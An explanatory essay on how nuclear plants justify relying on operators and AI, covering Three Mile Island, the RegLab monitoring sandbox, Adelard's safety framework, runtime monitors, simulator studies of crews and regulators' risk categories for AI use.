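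Suppose the core can go 40 minutes without an operator's help, and ten crews in a simulator take between 14 and 22 minutes to start the right pump. Even the slowest crew has 18 minutes to spare, a margin that aircraft warnings cannot provide. But ten successes in ten trials are weak evidence that crews rarely fail, since at 95% confidence the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. Crews in a simulator also know that an accident is coming. The argument for relying on operators therefore rests mainly on the long margin, and the trials check that nothing in the control room makes the task unworkable.

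*Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems* (Valiaveedu, 2026) describes a newer category in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Part 53 rules for reactors that rely on their own systems to deal with accidents, with even less operator action.

### Three Mile Island

A rule that operators need not act for 30 minutes does not stop them from acting. On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor tripped within seconds, as it should have. A relief valve opened to release pressure but stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

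About two minutes into the accident, the emergency cooling pumps started automatically. Steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the pressuriser, the tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water, and the instruments showed its level rising. A rising level normally means there is plenty of water, and the operators had been trained never to let this tank fill completely. Less than five minutes into the accident, they shut off one emergency pump and cut back the flow from the others. More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve to stop the leak, and about half the core melted.

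The presidential commission under John Kemeny concluded that the accident at Three Mile Island would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The automatic protection had worked. A proof that the pumps start whenever the pressure falls too low and an analysis showing that the core needed no help from the operators in the first half hour would both have been correct, but both would have relied on the unstated assumption that the operators would do no harm.

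Evidence against that assumption already existed. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, so there was no damage. An engineer at the manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but no warning reached Three Mile Island.

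Operators need to be able to stop the pumps, because a pump can start when it should not, as a third of the Finnish design issues illustrate. After the accident, regulators made it easier to judge when stopping is safe. American plants had to install a direct indication of the relief valve's position and a display of how close the cooling water is to boiling. Under new emergency procedures, operators were to respond to the plant's symptoms without first having to diagnose the cause. The procedures also set conditions for cutting back the cooling.

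Those conditions also allow a more precise $H$. It can be "the operator stops the pumps only if the water is far enough below boiling" rather than "the operator does no harm", and a tool can check whether the core stays covered under that rule. Crews still need training in the rule, and simulator trials are needed to test whether they follow it.

### What carries over to machine learning

The separation of protection from control carries over best to AI systems. As in the Simplex architecture, Darlington's engineers did not have to prove anything about the computers that ran the reactor, so a neural network could do part of that work without proof too. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, gives the example of a learned controller for the level of a tank in a chemical plant, where a conventional controller could not do the job. If engineers confine such a controller to a few known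 inputs and outputs, they can test it for that use, and conventional protection limits the damage if it fails. Valiaveedu proposes the same arrangement and calls the conventional systems "Guardian Angels".

Giving operators plenty of time and validating them in a simulator also apply to AI systems, and simulator validation requires no knowledge of how the software works inside. A trained network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can document, test and freeze it like other software.

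The tables do not work for most of the tasks for which people want machine learning, which have the same specification problem as recognising a pedestrian. For example, nobody has a complete table of conditions and results for diagnosing a fault from hundreds of alarms. Without such a table, there is nothing to compare the network with and nothing to check for gaps and overlaps.

Two other Darlington practices also work less well for neural networks. The redesign confined each likely change to one module, so engineers could re-verify a small part, whereas retraining can alter every weight in a network. The regulator could judge the software from one slice of it because each piece of code corresponded to a stated requirement, which is not true of a group of neurons.

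Statistical testing remains an option, but Bye contrasts AI systems that answer correctly 94% of the time with nuclear process control, which requires failure rates of around one in a million. The test data would also have to include situations like the one at Three Mile Island, where a light misled the crew about a valve. An AI adviser that had learned to read that light as the crew did could have confirmed their mistake.

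## AI monitoring of nuclear plants under regulatory review

In the International RegLab Project, regulators and nuclear companies worked through what it would take to justify an AI that monitors a plant's instruments. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an arm of the OECD, co-ordinates the project. RegLab is a regulatory sandbox, in which participants invent an application of a new technology and examine it together with no licence at stake. Britain's ONR had tried the method earlier. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* describes ONR's pilot, which used mock safety, security and environment cases for using AI to plan maintenance and to operate robots in confined spaces.

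### An invented monitor

NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* sets out the use case for the first full RegLab cycle. An AI would follow real-time data from a large number of sensors and pick out behaviour that departs from what is normal for the plant. The project had four aims for it:

- detect plant faults early;
- understand and manage the plant's risk as it changes;
- schedule maintenance according to risk;
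- justify running the plant closer to its operating limits.

The project has members in seven countries. In October 2025, about 30 regulators, plant operators, vendors and technologists met in Toronto to examine the idea. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the group built a mock case covering safety, security, environmental protection and safeguards (the controls that keep nuclear material out of weapons).

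The fourth aim relies on the AI far more than the first does. Suppose a temperature drifts at half a degree a minute towards the limit at which the reactor trips, and operators on their normal checks would notice after 12 minutes. If the plant runs 10 degrees below the limit, they have 8 minutes left to act. If it runs 4 degrees below, the reactor trips after 8 minutes, before they notice. An AI that spots the drift within 2 minutes gives them 6 minutes to act, but only if it works. If the AI fails, the protection system still shuts the reactor down, so the core is no less protected, but the plant now uses this last defence more often.

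### What the participants concluded

The participants saw value in the monitor, including earlier fault detection and lower costs. Most of their concerns were about how to justify relying on it. NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* says they concluded that explainability, the ability to account for an output in terms people can check, is not enough alone where a failure would seriously affect safety. They wanted AI systems to "show their working" in a form that auditors can check and quantify, and they still wanted defence in depth, the nuclear practice of placing several independent barriers between a fault and an accident.

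For the fourth aim, Nuclear News reports, they stressed diverse and redundant barriers. One option was a hybrid system in which fixed rules or a physics model must corroborate the AI's output. Another was to use the AI only as a second analysis alongside the conventional one. They also suggested tight boundaries to prevent use of the AI outside the conditions it was trained on, and independent checks of its data.

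Some of the difficulties had little to do with the algorithm. Participants expected workers to fear for their jobs and lose skills. Live plant data could help regulators as well as operators, but participants worried that it might shift legal responsibility. If an inspector can see the same warning as the control room operators, it becomes less clear who should have acted on it.

The mock case showed that much of the guidance an applicant would need does not exist yet. The NEA's summary recommends working groups to write it, with five priorities: standards for verifying and validating AI, practical boundaries for its use, ways to manage the remaining risk, training for both developers and nuclear staff, and common data formats. In a survey of AI in the nuclear industry, the Swedish regulator SSM (2025) also noted a lack of guidance on which algorithm or method to use for a given application.

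### Why the argument cannot rest on the AI

The ONR also commissioned a more detailed framework from Adelard, a British safety consultancy. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) starts from a problem that camera networks also pose for cars. The training data serve as the specification, and they may not match what the designers meant.

British practice for safety software relies on careful development and independent checks, and Adelard argues that AI weakens both. Good practice for developing AI is still unsettled, and following it does not remove faults stage by stage, because nobody can trace a requirement to a particular part of a trained model. Independent testers can only try inputs one at a time, and a model that is right on two neighbouring inputs may be wrong on one between them. Adelard therefore considers it infeasible at present for an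 AI component to be as reliable as conventional software.

Verification tools cannot fill the gap, because a property such as "the AI reports every inconsistency in the plant" leaves "inconsistency" undefined.

Adelard justifies the whole arrangement, which it calls an AI-modulated system. This includes the AI, the people who use it, the equipment around it and the work that went into training the AI. In the formula $E, H, S \vdash R$, the argument relies little on the part of $S$ that describes the AI and more on $H$ and the conventional equipment.

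### Three claims a plant could make

Adelard sets out three claims that could support such a case:

1. The plant can tolerate a failure of the AI, because no output it produces can cause a hazard.
2. The AI could cause a hazard, but other parts of the system, automatic or human, prevent it.
3. The AI could cause a hazard, but using it removes or reduces larger ones.

A real case would probably combine them hazard by hazard. All three must also meet the British legal test that risks are as low as reasonably practicable.

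The first claim suits an AI with no safety role, or one whose output has fixed safe bounds, such as a controller that can only move a valve within a harmless range. Adelard warns that a harmless output is not enough to justify using the AI, since a random number generator confined to the same range would also be harmless. The claim is also less secure for systems that only give information. Even if an AI that analyses plant logs cannot trip the reactor, an operator could do so because of its analysis, so showing that the AI is not wired to the safety systems does not establish independence.

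For the second claim, it matters whether the other safeguard is a machine or a person. Hansen reports that the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) wrote in their joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), that no method yet exists to quantify the probability that an AI component fails. A cautious analyst would then assume that it always fails and ask whether the remaining safeguards are sufficient. A conventional trip system works as well as it did before the AI was installed, but operators may perform worse because they may have stopped looking for what the AI is supposed to find.

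The third claim needs figures for both. Suppose that operators working alone miss 10% of developing faults. With the AI, they miss 2% of the faults it flags and 40% of those it does not, because they have come to rely on it. If the AI misses a share $p$ of faults, the operators miss

$$0.40\,p + 0.02\,(1-p)$$

This is less than 10% as long as $p$ is below about 21%. That is a modest target, since nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million. Thirteen faults in a row without a miss would show this with 95% confidence, if they were a fair sample of the faults the plant will have. So in this example the AI need not be very reliable to be worth having, provided conventional protection stays in place. The 40% is harder to establish because it requires observing operators as they use an AI that is wrong.

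The argument differs across the four RegLab aims. Early detection could rest on the first claim if all existing alarms and checks remain and operators keep doing the checks. Maintenance planning could rest on the second, because engineers have time to review a schedule before anyone follows it. Running closer to the limits reduces the margin that made the AI's failures tolerable, so it would need either the second claim with a safeguard that doesn't depend on operators noticing a failure, or the third with good evidence.

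### Three kinds of monitor

Automatic safeguards that support the second claim are usually runtime monitors. Adelard distinguishes environment monitors, which check the AI's inputs, health monitors, which check its internal state, and behaviour monitors, which check its outputs.

An environment monitor tries to determine whether the plant is in a condition the AI was prepared for. Checking each sensor against its own range is easy but not sufficient. Suppose the training data include reactor power and coolant flow anywhere from 50% to 100%, but the two always rose and fell together. Full power with half the flow would pass both range checks, although the training data include nothing like it. With 1,000 sensors there are 499,500 pairs to consider, plus larger combinations. A learned monitor could look for unfamiliar combinations, but it would raise the same doubts as the AI it was checking.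 Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect unfamiliar inputs, and suggests narrowing the conditions in which the plant uses the AI.

A health monitor might read the confidence value that many models attach to an answer. Adelard regards these values as approximations at best, which should not be treated as probabilities or used in reliability calculations. The AI itself usually produces them, so they can be wrong when its answer is wrong.

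A behaviour monitor most closely resembles the Simplex architecture. It keeps the AI's outputs within bounds that engineers know to be safe. Stricter bounds are easier to check but lose more of the AI's benefit. This approach works well for an AI that moves a valve, but the RegLab monitor raises alarms, and its worst output is silence during a fault. A range check cannot detect this failure, because silence is also the correct output when there is no fault.

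The hybrid that the RegLab participants proposed could catch some of these faults that the AI fails to report. For example, the heat that leaves the reactor should match the heat that arrives at the steam generators, allowing for known losses. A short program that engineers can verify can compare the two regardless of what the AI reports. It would miss any fault that doesn't affect the heat balance.

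When a monitor finds a problem, something has to take over the AI's task. Adelard expects this to be a person, because AI is often used for tasks that no conventional system can do.

### From noticing a problem to correcting it

Adelard sets out eight steps that the person and their colleagues then have to take. The right-hand column applies them to an invented case in which the AI reports a cooling pump as normal although its bearings are wearing out.

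| Step | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem detection | Someone suspects that something is wrong | A technician hears an unusual noise from the pump |
| Problem indication | They tell someone who can look into it | The technician calls the control room |
| Error detection | Someone establishes that there is an error | A hand-held vibration meter contradicts the AI |
| Error indication | They report it to someone who can act | The control room tells the engineer in charge of the AI |
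| Error explanation | Someone locates the error and its cause | The plant replaced the pump's sensor after the AI's training |
| Error investigation | Staff examine logs, data and the system's behaviour | Engineers compare old and new sensor readings |
| Error control | Someone stops the error from doing more harm | Staff stop relying on the AI for this pump |
| Error correction | Engineers remove the cause | They retrain the AI and test it again |

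This response model is much more detailed than "the operator notices and acts in time", and it shows how a chain of mostly reliable steps can fail. If each of the seven steps up to error control succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, staff would control only about 70% of the errors they should. A plant can shorten the chain by letting operators stop relying on the AI as soon as they suspect it. With only two steps, suspicion and control, the response would succeed about 90% of the time. Operators would lose some useful advice when the suspicion is wrong, which is acceptable only if the plant can run without the AI.

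The later steps depend on the first, which in the example came from a technician's experience with pumps. Adelard writes that operators who take responsibility for an AI's output need to be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. It also notes that a plant may want AI so that it can employ less skilled, cheaper operators. A plant that did so could not count on those operators to detect the AI's errors.

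An AI may reach a correct answer by an unfamiliar route, and an operator who becomes suspicious and intervenes may interrupt a sound plan. Adelard also criticises the habit of placing a person in the loop as a "liability sink", someone to blame for errors they had no practical way to find.

### Why explanations are not enough

An explanation could help with several of these steps, particularly the fifth, but it has to be correct and the operator has to understand it. Adelard finds that current explainable AI does not meet that standard. The model learned patterns from data and has no engineering model of the plant from which to give reasons, and it may produce a fluent account that has little to do with how it reached the answer. In a companion document, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), Adelard asks whether the written reasoning of recent models is an explanation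 at all, or only a trace of the steps.

Other models are easier to follow. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, can show exactly which readings led to an alarm. Adelard accepts that explanations may improve as designers aim for them from the start. But better explanations would not help an operator notice a fault that the RegLab monitor misses, because the AI explains only the alarms it raises.

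Explanations can also do harm when the AI is wrong but its reasons look sound. Some physicians, for example, gave up correct answers after reading CORA's citations. In a control room, the important check is one that does not come from the AI, such as a second instrument or a heat balance.

### What simulator experiments have found

The 40% in the earlier calculation was invented, and experiments with reactor operators have not yet produced a real figure. Most of the published work concerns conventional automation, and much of it comes from the Halden project in Norway, run by the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE). Its researchers test licensed crews in full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole control room.

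Some of the research responded to what psychologists call the lumberjack model, named for the idea that a taller tree falls harder. Under this model, the more a machine does, the better people perform while it works, and the worse they perform and the less they understand when it fails. The main support is a 2014 analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, which combined 18 studies. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 had participants who were not students. Those four used military personnel, air traffic controllers and airline pilots, and in one the military personnel worked outside their own field. None involved reactor operators.

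In Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, licensed crews carried out realistic procedures on a full-scope simulator. The crews' awareness of the plant's condition rose with the degree of automation, whereas the model predicts that it falls. One experiment cannot overturn 18 others, but this one's participants and tasks most resemble those in a real control room.

Other Halden experiments tested whether it helps to make automation transparent by displaying what it is doing and why. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, wrote that operators must be able to understand and predict automation for it to deliver its benefits. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three full-scope experiments with licensed crews. In the first two, the displays showed the workings of local equipment such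 as interlocks and controllers, and crews performed better. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own "agent" displays, and the benefit did not reappear. The third case is the closest to an AI adviser, so the result gives reason to doubt that displaying an AI's activity will be enough.

Halden has since turned to studying what happens when automation fails. The Halden Project (2024) describes small studies in which single operators use a simulator of a small modular reactor, a factory-built design with much lower output than a conventional plant. IFE (2024) scheduled results from the second study for a meeting in May 2025. A single operator has no colleague to question a wrong assumption, so the results may not carry over to a full crew.

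In the United States, Idaho National Laboratory built a computerised support system that works with a diagnostic program from Argonne National Laboratory to help operators spot faults earlier. The Idaho laboratory tested prototypes in two studies with a total of three licensed crews. If three crews all handled a scenario correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Such a trial can reveal a bad display but gives little evidence of how often crews would miss an error. A pilot experiment in an Idaho training simulator came closer to testing the effect of wrong advice. It gave licensed operators false indicator readings in some scenarios, as a cyberattack might.

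Korean researchers have collected more data on how often operators make mistakes. In a project called HuREX, the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) recorded licensed operators on full-scope simulators of a fully digital control room. Idaho took a cheaper approach, using student operators on simplified simulators. Research for the US regulator, the NRC, reanalysed both sets of data to see how automation and checking, by the operator or a colleague, affect reliability. A KAERI paper on AI advice was on the programme that IFE (2025) issued for a Halden meeting in October 2026. To counter over-reliance, it proposes "deliberate cognitive friction", which generally means small obstacles that make people think before they accept an answer. For example, doctors might record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The paper presents a framework, so the effect on crews still needs to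 be measured.

A trial could measure the missing figure by planting errors in the AI's advice, including failures to warn, and counting how many the crews caught. Licensed crews are scarce, which limits how precise such a trial can be. Ten crews facing three planted errors each would give 30 results. If they missed 40%, the true rate could be about 18 percentage points higher or lower, and the uncertainty would be greater if each crew tended to respond the same way every time. *Human Factors Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Power Plants* (Mortenson, Kovesdi and Mohon, 2025) also identifies gaps in research on how people and AI would work together in a plant.

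### Where the regulators stand

In their 2024 paper, the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators sort uses of AI by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without human involvement.

| | AI informs or assists people | AI acts, with little or no supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little effect on safety or security | Region one: most flexibility | Region two: needs upkeep, and people have less time to step in |
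| Failure could have a significant effect | Region three: people must check the output robustly before using it | Region four: the AI must work, or sturdier systems must make up for its failure |

Regions three and four differ in how much time people have to check the AI's output. Engineers can check an AI's design for a safety system over several weeks, but nobody can check a control signal that takes effect at once. The regulators' example shows that a use that looks harmless can still affect safety. An AI decides that a turbine needs less maintenance, so the turbine trips more often, and each trip can trip the reactor and put unnecessary demands on its protection system.

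CNSC, ONR and NRC recommend using the simplest technology that will do the job, and using conventional safeguards alongside AI where its failures are hard to foresee. They expect applicants to start from existing standards, including IEC 60880, and identify what those standards don't cover. Their paper is neither a requirement nor guidance, and approval in one country would not bind the others.

Adelard's route map adds a third scale for whether anyone could detect a failure. On autonomy alone, a system that gives information or advice rates as low risk. If its failures are undetectable, it rates as medium risk when its role in safety is minor and high risk when its role is critical. The RegLab monitor's missed alerts would count as undetectable. Adelard also warns that an advisory system could be high-risk if it could mislead operators during critical operations. It recommends developing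 methods for limited control before attempting full autonomy, and judges that the nuclear industry is still early in the route map's first phase.

International work has continued since the paper. In April, the ONR published *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), a summary of another AI sandbox. NEA's *Advancing regulatory readiness through AIxpertise project* describes a separate project in which Canadian, German and American experts discussed transparency, validation and how to measure uncertainty. RegLab held a second workshop in South Korea in May 2026. Its third cycle, on remote operations, was due later that year, according to NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026).

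One of the NRC's technical reports describes its test of a machine-learning system that monitors the recirculation pumps of a simulated boiling water reactor. The data came from a full-scope simulator and covered steady operation at full power and six kinds of pump fault. This is a sensible first test, but it leaves out startup, shutdown and other faults that a plant may have.

The NRC's strategic plan for AI covers fiscal years 2023 to 2027 and entered its last year in October 2026. The agency is also under pressure to move faster, because one of President Trump's May 2025 executive orders directed it to decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application and to finish revising its rules by November 2026. AI may help to prepare those applications, and in April 2026 the Department of Energy announced that it had used an AI tool to draft a chapter of one. Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan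 for AI in NRC licensing* reports that the next steps include a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies, and a formal NRC working group on AI-assisted licensing. A wrong sentence in a safety analysis belongs in region three because reviewers have time to find it, but only if they read an AI-drafted chapter as carefully as one that a person wrote.

### What AI does in plants now

IEEE Spectrum reported in October 2026 that AI in American plants handles documents and has no access to the controls. According to Shakudo, a software vendor, the first commercial on-site installation of generative AI was at Diablo Canyon in California, and the plant's owner, PG&E, announced it in November 2024. The system searches the plant's large store of technical documents. Employees can check its answers against the source documents, which makes this one of the easier uses to justify.

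Other tools predict how the plant will behave. Nuclear Engineering International describes an agreement between the operator Constellation and Blue Wave, whose tools learn from past plant data. One forecasts the reactor's eigenvalue, which measures the balance of the chain reaction. Testing at Constellation's plants began in 2022. One motive is that sensors lose accuracy over time. If enough of them fail, the reactor has to reduce power or shut down, which costs millions of dollars a day.

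The closest counterpart to the RegLab monitor in the American work is an algorithm from Argonne. Its developer, Richard Vilim, told Federal News Network's *Powering the future* that a utility once sent fault-free data to see whether the algorithm would raise a false alarm, and it did not. He also said that in 17 hours of archived data from a plant start-up, the algorithm found that a heat-transfer component had begun to foul, which the operators had missed at the time. These are two anecdotes from the developer, but they test for both errors that matter, false alarms and misses, and show the kind of benefit that the third claim would have to include.

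Frequent false alarms could lead operators to ignore the AI's warnings. If the AI checks the plant once a minute and wrongly reports a fault in a healthy plant once in every 1,000 checks, it would raise about 526 false alarms a year. If ten real faults developed in that year, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real, even if it caught every fault. Requiring several abnormal readings in a row would reduce false alarms but delay warnings of real faults.

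### The case for fewer operators

Advocates of more autonomy cite the need for more power. *Human-Centered and Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a paper from Idaho, says the United States needs another 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, which would roughly double today's total, and argues that adding it will require much more automation.

The cost argument for remote monitoring is strongest for microreactors, which produce a few megawatts for a remote town or a military base. Suppose that a control room needs 24 licensed operators to cover every shift, at $200,000 a year each. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time, their pay comes to about 60 cents per megawatt-hour. For a 5-megawatt reactor, it comes to about $122, more than many customers pay for electricity. If the same 24 operators ran 20 such reactors from one remote control room, the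 figure would fall to about $6.

The small reactor's lower heat output after shutdown also supports the case. An hour after shutdown, its fuel gives off only about 150 kilowatts of heat, compared with more than 30 megawatts for the large reactor. A designer may be able to let the small reactor's heat escape through the structure without pumps or an operator. If so, an AI failure falls under Adelard's first claim, because the reactor stays safe whatever the AI does.

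Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*. They value such passive measures but do not consider them sufficient for every accident, and they rule out full autonomy in practice. Their deciding test is whether control can pass between the machine and the operator at an acceptable risk. The failures they list include the machine requesting help too late, the operator taking over without knowing the plant's condition, and the operator handing control back while a warning is still showing. Each could become a fault in a formal model, as the silent pilot did for the cockpit assistant.

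In a 2010 incident at Arkansas Nuclear One that did not involve AI, staff did not complete a switch of the control rods from automatic to manual control, and power rose excessively within about 40 seconds. British designers normally plan for a plant to need no human action in the first 30 minutes of a fault. An AI that hands a fast-moving fault to a person removes that allowance.

With remote supervision, several reactors may need the operator's attention at once. If each of 20 reactors needed attention 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more would need it simultaneously for a total of about six days a year. The overlap could be greater because the reactors would probably run the same AI, and Adelard warns that identical systems can all fail for the same reason. A flaw that appears in cold weather could cause all of a region's reactors to need attention on the same night,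 leaving one control room with the fewest people available for each.
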